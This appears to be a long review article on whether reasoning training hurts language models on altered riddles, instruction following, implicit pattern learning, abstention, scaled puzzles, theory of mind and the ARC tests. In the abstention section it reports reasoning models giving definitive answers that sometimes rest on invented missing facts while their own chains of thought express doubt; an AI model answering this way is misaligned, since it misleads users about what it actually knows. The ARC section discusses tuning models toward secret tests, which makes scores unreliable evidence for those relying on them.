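Turning thinking on lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 30 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 20. The weights are the same in both settings, so the loss comes from writing the long chain of thought. The loss is not inevitable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's score did not fall and QwQ-32B solved more puzzles than the instruction-tuned model it is paired with.

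V3 and R1 were about equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. The published figures imply that V3 missed the puzzle's conditions and answered wrongly in about 19% of runs, and identified them but still answered wrongly in about 27%. For R1, the shares were about 3% and 47%. On this measure, R1 nearly always identified the conditions but often failed to apply them.

The check probably exaggerates this contrast because the judge is given only the first 15 paragraphs. For a short response, that may be the whole response, including a wrong solution, which makes the judge likely to mark the conditions as missed. A long chain may restate the conditions correctly in those paragraphs and depart from them only later.

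The maths half of the test has a more basic problem. Of the six items that Jang and colleagues print, two have wrong answers in the key and a third has no answer. The key lists $x = -1$ as a solution of an equation whose denominator is zero at that value, and it gives 1/36 as the smallest value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. The third item asks for the least value of a sum that has none, because one of its numbers may be anything above 1. Six items are too few to estimate the error rate for all 84, but faults like these penalise a model that checks its work. The puzzles have much simpler answers, so their results deserve more weight.

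Jang and colleagues also tested one model on the unaltered maths problems. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the originals from AIME, an American school competition, and 29.6% of the altered versions. Capping its thinking at 2,000 tokens raised the altered score to 51.5% but cut the original score to 28.7%. Telling the model to accept the problem as stated worked better overall. The best of three wordings raised the altered score to 42.7%, about the same as with thinking off (43.4%), without lowering the original score.

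Jang and colleagues emphasise that the rigidity persists despite such hints, and 42.7% is far below 72.8%. But on these problems, one sentence removed nearly all of the difference between thinking and not thinking. They also concede that suspecting a typo is not necessarily wrong. An odd condition in a famous problem is often a mistake, and a model that cannot get clarification has to choose an interpretation without it.

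### Instructions about the form of an answer

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths prompts with formatting demands attached, such as answering in Chinese, avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase. Some prompts combined two or three demands, and a program checked whether the answers complied. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every demand on 50.7% of the prompts.

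That score is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because there is no score for the model's predecessor to compare it with. Fu and colleagues provide better evidence by training known models only on maths. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B complied fully on 16.0% of prompts. Training it to imitate worked reasoning cut this to 7.9%, and reinforcement learning without imitation cut it to 10.5%. Average maths accuracy rose from 13.6% to 23.1% and 28.4% respectively.

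The three other starting models complied on only about 10% of prompts before training, so their compliance could not fall much, and most of their declines are small enough to be due to chance. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is harder to dismiss, because it followed instructions better before the training than after it, even though base models are bad at following instructions.

Changing the reward helped in that case. Fu and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward when the model marked off its reasoning with the prescribed tags. Compliance after reinforcement learning was 14.5%, close to where it started, though maths accuracy rose only to 24.8%. The extra reward was unrelated to commas or closing phrases, and it made almost no difference to two models that had already specialised in maths.

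Fu and colleagues also tried repeating the instruction at the end of the chain of thought, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's full compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently carry out many of the instructions it had not followed before. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. If so, the model can interpret the instruction but fails to act on it.

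*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) mostly tested how ordinary models perform when asked to reason step by step. On the 541 prompts of IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse when asked to reason first, with Llama 3 8B falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reading the responses, Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped with some demands, such as producing valid code formats or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model planned the content and lost track of a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

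In Li and colleagues' paired comparisons, the reasoning models scored only slightly lower on IFEval than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and R1 83.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% with thinking off and 90.2% with it on. Li and colleagues call these drops consistent, but gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

Fu and colleagues' model got worse at following instructions and R1 did not, most likely because R1 also had general training, while Fu and colleagues stopped after maths. R1-Zero, which had no general training, scored far lower than R1 on IFEval. So training on checked problems can damage instruction-following, but ordinary post-training can apparently repair most of the damage.

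Li and colleagues also compared four ways to reduce the harm from step-by-step prompting. Having the model review and revise its draft raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above its 63.6% without any reasoning, but revision made the smallest models worse. Using a separately trained classifier to decide when to reason was more dependable, and brought Llama 3 8B back up to 69.7%.

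Reasoning models are much worse at following instructions about the chain of thought itself. *ReasonIF* (2025), from Together AI and Stanford, tested instructions such as reasoning in a given language or within a given length. None of the open models it covered, including R1, complied in more than a quarter of its chains. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that keep reasoning after being told to answer directly. These failures matter less to someone who only reads the answer, and they are unsurprising because the usual rewards depend on the answer and on little of what comes before it.

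### Patterns that are hard to put into words

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can learn some patterns better when they don't try to state them. In a typical experiment, people see strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules, called an artificial grammar. They can often tell whether a new string follows the rules without being able to say why. In some experiments, people who were told to look for the rules did worse.

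In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models. They generated 100 grammars, gave each model 15 valid strings at a time, and asked whether a new string fit the same grammar. The invalid strings differed from valid ones by one letter, and guessing would score 50%. On a subset of 440 questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, and o1-preview scored 57.7%.

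Those two models differ in much more than reasoning, but the study also tested individual models with and without it. On the full set of 4,400 questions, GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when asked to reason first. Writing out steps therefore lowered the score of a model without reasoning training by 23 points, and it probably explains much of o1-preview's deficit too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, scored slightly higher with reasoning (67.7%) than without (65.9%).

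Reasoning also made models worse at two of the other five tasks that Liu and colleagues borrowed from psychology: recognising faces and learning labels that have exceptions. Its effects on the remaining three were mixed, even though deliberation makes people worse at all six. Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences between people and models. For instance, people run out of working memory when they weigh up many features of an apartment or a car, but a model can write the features down.

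*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) later complicated the idea. It started from the possibility that tests of implicit bias, which look for stereotyped associations, depend on the same kind of statistical learning. Reasoning reduced measured bias by up to 91% in some settings, but the experiments also showed important limits to the proposed link with statistical learning. If the link holds at all, weakening a model's implicit associations is useful when they are stereotypes.

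Stating the hidden rules is a harder task. Jin, Zhang and colleagues showed models records of play from four games and asked what the rules were (*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, NeurIPS 2025; an earlier version is titled *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2025). In their variant of chess, each of eight pieces follows one rule. Four of the rules are ordinary, such as moving one square in any direction, and four are special, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

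Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On the first special chess rule, GPT-4o and V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues report similar gaps in the other games (poker, blackjack and a dice game).

The pairs are badly matched, however. The "R1" in this study has 32 billion parameters, so it is almost certainly one of the small distilled models, while the V3 it is compared with has 671 billion. Each of the other pairs consists of two different products from the same company. GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own. The gaps look too large and too regular for the grading to explain, but the size difference could account for much of the DeepSeek result.

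### How an error spreads along the chain

Jin and colleagues model a chain of thought as a series of steps, each of which poses a sub-question and moves the model's current belief towards the answer it gets. If $e_k$ is the distance between the belief and the truth after step $k$, then

$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$, between −1 and 1, is how well the sub-question addresses the remaining error, $\gamma_k$ is how far the belief moves, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random error in answering the sub-question. If $\gamma = 0.5$, a perfectly aimed sub-question ($\alpha = 1$) halves the existing error. A misleading one with $\alpha = -0.4$ increases it by a fifth, and later steps start from the larger error.

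They use this to derive a best length for the chain, with the expected error falling before it and rising after it. The equation doesn't guarantee such a turning point. If every step is equally reliable, the expected squared error after each step is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant, so it moves in only one direction. The error can fall and then rise only if later steps are worse than earlier ones.

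Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a reasoning chain with the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the chain went on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) sets out two rival explanations for the loss of accuracy in long chains. Errors may build up with each step, at a rate that depends on how hard the sub-tasks are, or the model's capacity for attention may run out.

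Jin and colleagues had two people read each failed chain of reasoning to find where the errors came from. In most settings, over 80% of failures came from answering a sub-question wrongly, and few came from asking the wrong sub-question or stopping at the wrong time. The most common mistake was unwarranted arithmetic, such as calculating with card suits or chess pieces as if they were numbers. It made up 40% to 61% of failures, depending on the game and model. In other failures, the model generalised from too few moves or invented a rule that nothing in the record supported.

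The error counts cover only reasoning models, so they can't show whether GPT-4o overuses arithmetic less often, though one might expect models trained heavily on maths to make this mistake.

Jin and colleagues improved the reasoning models' results by adding three things to their prompts: a template (list the pieces or cards, propose rules, check them against the record), worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by 20% to 40% on several special rules in chess and dice. With all three changes, the reasoning models outscored the non-reasoning ones in most games. The reasoning models therefore largely had the ability to find the rules, although the worked examples also showed them what sort of rule to look for.

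Shortening a model's reasoning helps only in some cases. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checked what a model would answer at successive points in its chain and found that it moved both towards and away from the correct answer. Methods that shortened the reasoning did not reliably stop the model from abandoning a correct answer. On questions about what other people believe or intend, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that limiting thinking tokens helped. It also helped to make the model reason before matching its conclusion to the answer options, because models often started from an option and looked for a justification.

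Newer models give mixed results too. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested simple operations on the characters in a string. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at a palindrome task and made essentially no difference to Gemma4-31B on such tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense trick questions, found that extended thinking helped when a question depended on social context but hurt on some questions about physics and the scope of a phrase. On those, the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer as it reasoned.

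### Questions that should go unanswered

A model's practised habit can also be to answer every question, even one that has no definite answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. They made some of the maths and science questions by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question. A model passes if it declines to answer, asks for the missing fact, or points out what is wrong.

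One study compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on maths and science, the subjects of their reasoning training. These pairs are better matched than those in most studies of released models. But there are only two pairs, and both reasoning models learned by imitation, so the result isn't direct evidence about RLVR.

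To study RLVR, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the published Tülu 3 checkpoints from each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during instruction tuning and preference tuning, then fell after RLVR. An exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during instruction tuning. The full-size R1 fits the pattern, declining far fewer factual questions than V3 in the test by Tu and colleagues.

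The reward offers a simple explanation. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right beats "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead cost $c$ points and declining cost nothing, a guess with probability $p$ of being right would pay only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the model should decline whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect that rewarding clear-cut correctness causes the problem, and they recommend including uncertain cases in reasoning training. Training by imitation doesn't use such a reward, but worked solutions that all end in an answer could teach the same habit.

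The models often do notice the problem. Their chains of thought expressed more doubt than their final answers, which were still definitive and sometimes relied on an invented version of the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem can be solved but fail to say so. These findings are hard to reconcile with Kirichenko and colleagues' claim of a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". In support of their claim, counting doubt in the chain of thought as abstention also produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, which is built to second-guess itself. If a model expresses doubt about everything, its doubt is little evidence that it recognises which questions it can't answer.

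More thinking did not help either model. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but abstention stayed flat on one maths set and worsened on another. They forced an answer once the model reached the limit, which might itself discourage it from declining. If that explained the result, however, abstention should have been worst at the shortest limits. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

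A system prompt that described when not to answer made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with few extra refusals of answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues regard this as a practical aid that does not fix the underlying weakness. It is still an easy improvement for developers, and further evidence that much of the failure comes from models answering despite uncertainty they can already express in their output.

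## Simple puzzles and reworded problems

A model is brittle if a small change to a problem, such as new numbers or a few extra steps, makes it fail. Researchers have repeatedly shown that reasoning models are brittle. This doesn't mean that they are more brittle than the models they are built from, which may fail after the same change or may not have solved the original problem.

Reasoning training has made a model worse at something only if the model now scores lower on it than its predecessor did. Suppose a standard model solves 60% of a set of problems and 40% of the altered versions, while the reasoning model built from it solves 95% and 60%. The reasoning model is more brittle in one sense, because its score falls by 35 points rather than 20, but it still solves more of the altered problems. The studies below contain only a few results in which a reasoning model scores lower than its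 predecessor.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In June 2025 a team at Apple published a study of how models cope as a puzzle grows. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size, N, they could increase without changing the basic task:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 8 disks need 255.
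- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a row that has one empty space. The shortest solution takes $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves, or 24 with four checkers of each colour.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a boat that holds two or three people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges N blocks from two stacks into one stack with a given order, and may only move the top block of a stack.

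Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked each move, and a single illegal move counted as failure, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, which uses the same weights in both modes, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model.

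On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used far fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the largest. R1, for example, succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine.

That collapse is evidence of brittleness, but not that reasoning training caused it, because the standard models also collapsed, and at smaller sizes. On puzzles too large for either kind of model, the standard models occasionally made more correct moves before their first mistake, which suggests that the training may contribute to brittleness. Over all sizes, however, the reasoning models got further on average, though less consistently.

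### The smallest puzzles

Only the results on small puzzles suggest that reasoning models do worse than the models they are built from. Shojaee and colleagues write in the abstract that standard models "surprisingly outperform" reasoning models, but in the results section they call the standard models' performance "comparable to, or even better than" that of reasoning models. They kept both descriptions in the NeurIPS version. The second description is safer because their graphs show accuracies without margins of error. With 25 attempts, the standard error for a model that is right 90% of the time is 6 points, so two such models could differ by up to about 17 points through chance alone.

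One of their two comparisons also favours the standard models. It gives both models the same total number of tokens and counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a standard model is right 70% of the time and uses 1,000 tokens per attempt, while a reasoning model is right 95% of the time and uses 10,000. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the reasoning model gets one attempt and the standard model gets ten. The standard model will almost certainly succeed at least once, so it scores higher despite being less accurate per attempt. The other comparison measures accuracy per attempt and doesn't have this problem. Shojaee and colleagues draw the same conclusion from both.

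They suggest that overthinking is part of the explanation. To study this, they extracted every complete solution from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and checked each one. For Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, earlier solutions tended to be right more often than later ones. With five to seven disks, later solutions were slightly more likely to be right, and with eight or more, nearly all solutions were wrong.

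A model that keeps reasoning after it has found the answer can abandon it. But the team's count exaggerates the decline, because it records each distinct solution only once, where it first appeared. If a model finds the right list of moves, confirms it twice and then tries one alternative that fails, the record shows a correct solution followed by a wrong one. The later solutions would look worse even if the model never changed its answer. Extra exploration also wastes tokens without necessarily changing the final answer.

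One of the printed examples is more direct evidence that thinking can reduce accuracy. In its reasoning on River Crossing with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly flagged a legal first move as breaking a rule. The move sent both actors across, which is allowed because both agents stay behind on the other bank. A standard model that wrote out a memorised solution would have had no chance to make this mistake.

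If the loss on small puzzles is real, it resembles the one Jang and colleagues found on altered riddles, where turning thinking on lowered some models' scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, any loss on small puzzles must again come from writing the chain of thought, so a user could avoid it by turning thinking off for easy problems.

### What the critics' objections apply to

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse on large puzzles came mostly from the design of the test. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection concerns the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a complete list of moves for Tower of Hanoi fits into the limit only if

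$$10\,(2^N - 1) \le 64{,}000$$

which holds up to 12 disks. Larger versions were therefore impossible to answer in full, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them. But most models collapsed before nine disks, when the list needs only a few thousand tokens.

Lawsen concedes this and argues that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early probably explains some failures, but not the typical one. With eight disks, the first illegal move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

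The objection about River Crossing is stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so the original test marked models down for not solving impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes too. Their conclusion about this puzzle still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

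Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models could therefore produce the method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, since programs for Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online. Shojaee and colleagues had already given models the method in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, so the difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

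Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that small error rates add up over a long list of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, it completes $m$ moves with probability $p^m$. R1's 18.2% success rate on eight disks (255 moves) corresponds to $p \approx 0.993$. At the same $p$, its success rate on nine disks (511 moves) would be about 3%, and 25 attempts could easily include no successes. The sudden drop from eight disks to nine could therefore happen without anything in the model breaking down at that point.

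A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. It doesn't account for the failures on 11-move River Crossing puzzles, or for Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes making its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks after getting through more than 100 moves with 10. Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 without random sampling, and this didn't delay its collapse.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues let models run code. Without code execution, the reasoning model o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and in some runs labelled solvable versions impossible. With it, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved every version they tried from two to five pairs, usually by running a program that searched through the possible moves.

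The two models differed at 20 pairs with a boat for four, where such a search takes too long. Both started with a plan that didn't work. GPT-4o carried out its plan and presented an invalid solution, while o4-mini simulated its plan, found that it failed, and switched to a method that worked. Here the standard model stuck to its method, which Khan and colleagues compare to the Einstellung effect. But this is a case study of two products, and it doesn't show how often either model would behave this way.

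Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the reasoning themselves, and that a program would bypass that reasoning. This is a reasonable aim, but the results with tools are more relevant to people who let these models run code, as users often do.

Nearly all of these objections apply to the large puzzles, where both kinds of model failed. One might also apply to the small ones. According to Lawsen, the original prompt for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, although the checker accepted any valid one, so a reasoning model could have gone wrong while looking for a shorter solution. But the shortest solution is easy to find with only a few blocks, and the objection concerns only one of the four puzzles. The critics have weakened the claim that reasoning models have hit a fundamental limit, but they have barely changed the case for the result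 on small puzzles, which remains plausible but has little evidence behind it.

### Alice's brother and his sisters

Making a puzzle larger also makes it harder. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by changing only the numbers in a short question. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The brother's sisters are Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is $M + 1$. With 3 brothers and 6 sisters the answer is 7, and with 4 brothers and 2 sisters it is 3. A reader who forgets to count Alice answers 6 or 2.

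All the numbers were 7 or less, so the arithmetic was no harder in one version than another. Even so, GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. Averaged over all versions, GPT-4 scored 48%, GPT-4o 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most other standard models scored below 40%.

Nezhurina and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations with control questions about the same family. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M) and how many girls there are in total (again M + 1). Models that failed the original question did well on these, and their scores varied little with the numbers. These models could therefore read the numbers, add, and count Alice as a girl, but they failed when they had to answer from the brother's point of view.

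By the time the researchers tested reasoning models, the original question had been online long enough to get into training data, which could raise scores without improving general reasoning. In a small experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored near zero, on examples of the question. The model then answered most versions correctly but still did badly on a similar question about both Alice and Bob. The researchers therefore tested the reasoning models on three newer problems, including one that replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends.

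The reasoning models did much better on average. Across the three problems, most of those with 32 billion parameters or more scored between 30% and 60%, while V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both far larger than 32 billion, stayed well below 20%. R1 scored 59% on the friends problem, but its accuracy, like that of most of the others, varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied little, though Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that these models had seen similar questions in training.

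Their conclusion that reasoning models still generalise poorly is fair. A model that solves olympiad problems shouldn't be thrown by a different number of friends. It would be a mistake, however, to compare the size of the swings and conclude that R1 is more brittle than V3. A model that is nearly always wrong has no room to vary. If its average accuracy over the versions is $p$, the standard deviation between versions can't exceed

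$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

which is 30 points for an average of 10% and 50 points for an average of 50%. A model that improves from 10% on all six versions to 100% on three and 20% on the other three swings far more than before, yet it has improved on every version. To show a loss, R1 would have to score below V3 on some version, and with V3's average so low there can't be many where that is possible.

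The distilled models' results vary too much to support generalising about learning by imitation. s1.1, built from Qwen2.5 32B, scored 70% on the friends problem, the best result among the eight models that the researchers list alongside their scores on standard benchmarks. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has the same number of parameters, scored 0.3%, yet it beat s1.1 on the 2024 AIME competition, 73% to 65%. Both models learned by imitating worked reasoning, so that alone can't explain the difference on the friends problem.

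### Keeping several possibilities open

Some problems are hard because a solver has to keep track of several possible answers before combining them. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) tested language and reasoning models on such problems, using relations between regions in space and between intervals in time, in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL.

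If meeting A starts before meeting B and ends during it, and B starts before meeting C and ends during it, then A starts before C starts and ends before C ends. But A could end before C begins, just as C begins, or partway through C. This is a single-path problem, because one chain of facts leads from A to C.

Adding a fourth meeting, D, gives a second path from A to C. D takes place entirely within A, and it starts before C and ends during it. This path shows that A is still going when C begins, but not whether A ends before C does, at the same time, or later. The only possibility that fits both paths is that A starts first and ends partway through C. A solver that settles on a single possibility for the first path, such as A ending before C begins, contradicts the second path and has to go back.

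Khalid and colleagues found that reasoning models generally did better than standard models on single-path problems but struggled with multi-path ones. Standard models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task did comparatively well but didn't generalise to the multi-path setting either. The paper's title describes both kinds of model as "shallow".

### Other people's beliefs

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a conclusion in favour of reasoning models. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The classic test is a story in which someone puts an object away and leaves, and somebody else moves it. The first person should look in the old place, because they have a false belief about where the object is.

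Models now pass the classic versions almost without error, so the researchers wrote altered stories that break the usual pattern. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer to the correct one. On the 14 altered stories, Claude scored the equivalent of 10 with thinking on and 7 with thinking off.

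The difference comes entirely from six stories on which Claude got half marks with thinking off. A model could earn half marks by coming close or by changing its answer after a follow-up question. de Haan and colleagues infer that thinking makes a model more reliable at finding a solution it could already reach, and the shoe box example supports this. But the test is small, and the researchers didn't ask Claude the follow-up question when thinking was on, because they graded its reasoning instead. They also acknowledge that Claude with thinking off is not a base model.

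Claude failed four stories both with thinking on and with thinking off. In one, somebody moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where anyone entering the room would see it. With thinking on, Claude called this a classic false belief task and said that the owner would look on the chest. This is the same kind of mistake a model makes when it gives the famous answer to an altered riddle. But Claude also scored zero on this story with thinking off, so thinking did not make it more brittle here.

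de Haan and colleagues also reproduce scores from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), and these include a clear loss. One of the benchmarks, ParaphrasedToMi, mixes stories in which a character has a false belief with stories in which the character's belief is true. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
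|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.0 | 75.5 | 57.3 |
| QwQ-32B preview | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 |

On average, o1-preview beats GPT-4o by 8.5 points, but it does 44.5 points worse than GPT-4o when the character's belief is true. A model that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100 on false beliefs and 0 on true ones, and o1-preview comes closer to that pattern than GPT-4o does. GPT-4o tends to make the opposite error and misses most of the false beliefs.

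Reasoning training doesn't always push a model in this direction. QwQ-32B preview did better on true beliefs than the larger Qwen 2.5 72B but worse on false ones. Thinking longer also had inconsistent effects. When reasoning effort went from low to high, o3-mini's score on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, while o1's rose from 37% to 49%.

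## Unfamiliar games and abstract patterns: the ARC tests

Altered riddles and false-belief stories resemble texts that models have read many times, so a model can fail them by recalling the familiar version. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a test that gives models much less to recall. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a test of it should use tasks that the test-taker hasn't practised.

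Two more versions have followed, and scores on all three have risen steeply since reasoning models appeared. The rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models can't adapt, but it is harder to determine how much of it comes from reasoning training.

### Grid tasks

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

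*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple task in this format. Each input grid contains several coloured objects, and the output is the same grid without the top and bottom objects. A person sees the objects straight away, but a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, one per colour.

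Every task has its own rule, so memorising solutions doesn't help, and a few examples give a model little to extract statistics from. Working out the rules takes only knowledge that small children have, such as that objects hold together or that one thing can be inside another. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several steps or rules in a task. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 in the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the launch paper for the third test. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition.

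### Reasoning and non-reasoning models on the same grids

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recounts. Late that year a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with more computation. In June 2025 the foundation compared models of both kinds in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. These are some of its results:

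| Model | Reasoning model? | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | yes | 60.8% | 6.5% | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking on) | yes | 35.7% | 8.6% | $1.25 |
| Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | yes | 16.5% | 0.4% | $0.0099 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 15.8% | 1.3% | $0.06 |
| Grok 3 | no | 5.5% | 0.0% | $0.0093 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no | 4.4% | 0.0% | $0.0078 |

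On ARC-AGI-1, every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning one. The most useful comparison is between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini. Grok 3 Mini, the reasoning model, is much smaller but scored three times as high at almost the same cost. Neither size nor a bigger budget explains its lead, though its training data might.

The comparison is limited because ARC Prize tested only three non-reasoning models, and DeepSeek-V3, the natural comparison for R1, was not one of them. The table above leaves out the third, GPT-4.1-Nano, a very small model that scored zero. Nearly every model failed ARC-AGI-2, and a difference between 0.4% and 0.0% is meaningless. But the ARC-AGI-1 results clearly count against the idea that reasoning models are worse at picking up a new rule.

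The launch paper adds that "base LLMs" still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses the term for any general-purpose language model that answers without extended reasoning, so the claim covers instruction-tuned models as well as raw base models.

### Practice on similar grids

The top scores on both grid tests are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 22 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are weaker evidence of learning on the spot than early scores were, because developers have had time to prepare their models for the tests.

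*ARC-AGI-3* describes how that could work. A model invents new grid tasks, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of repetitions, the invented tasks cover the range of possible tasks so densely that little in the real test is new to the model, even though the test tasks stay secret. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. Developers have a motive, since four leading companies cited ARC scores in their model documentation in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

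The evidence it published is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model called the digit 3 green and 6 magenta, following the usual ARC colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score. Some exposure was hard to avoid, because the public tasks have been online since 2019.

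A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model of only 4 billion parameters. They trained it on synthetic tasks and let it keep updating its weights during the test. The best general-purpose reasoning model in ARC Prize's June comparison had scored 8.6%. The two figures come from different hidden sets, but practice had evidently made the small model competitive with far larger ones.

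### Right answers from unintended rules

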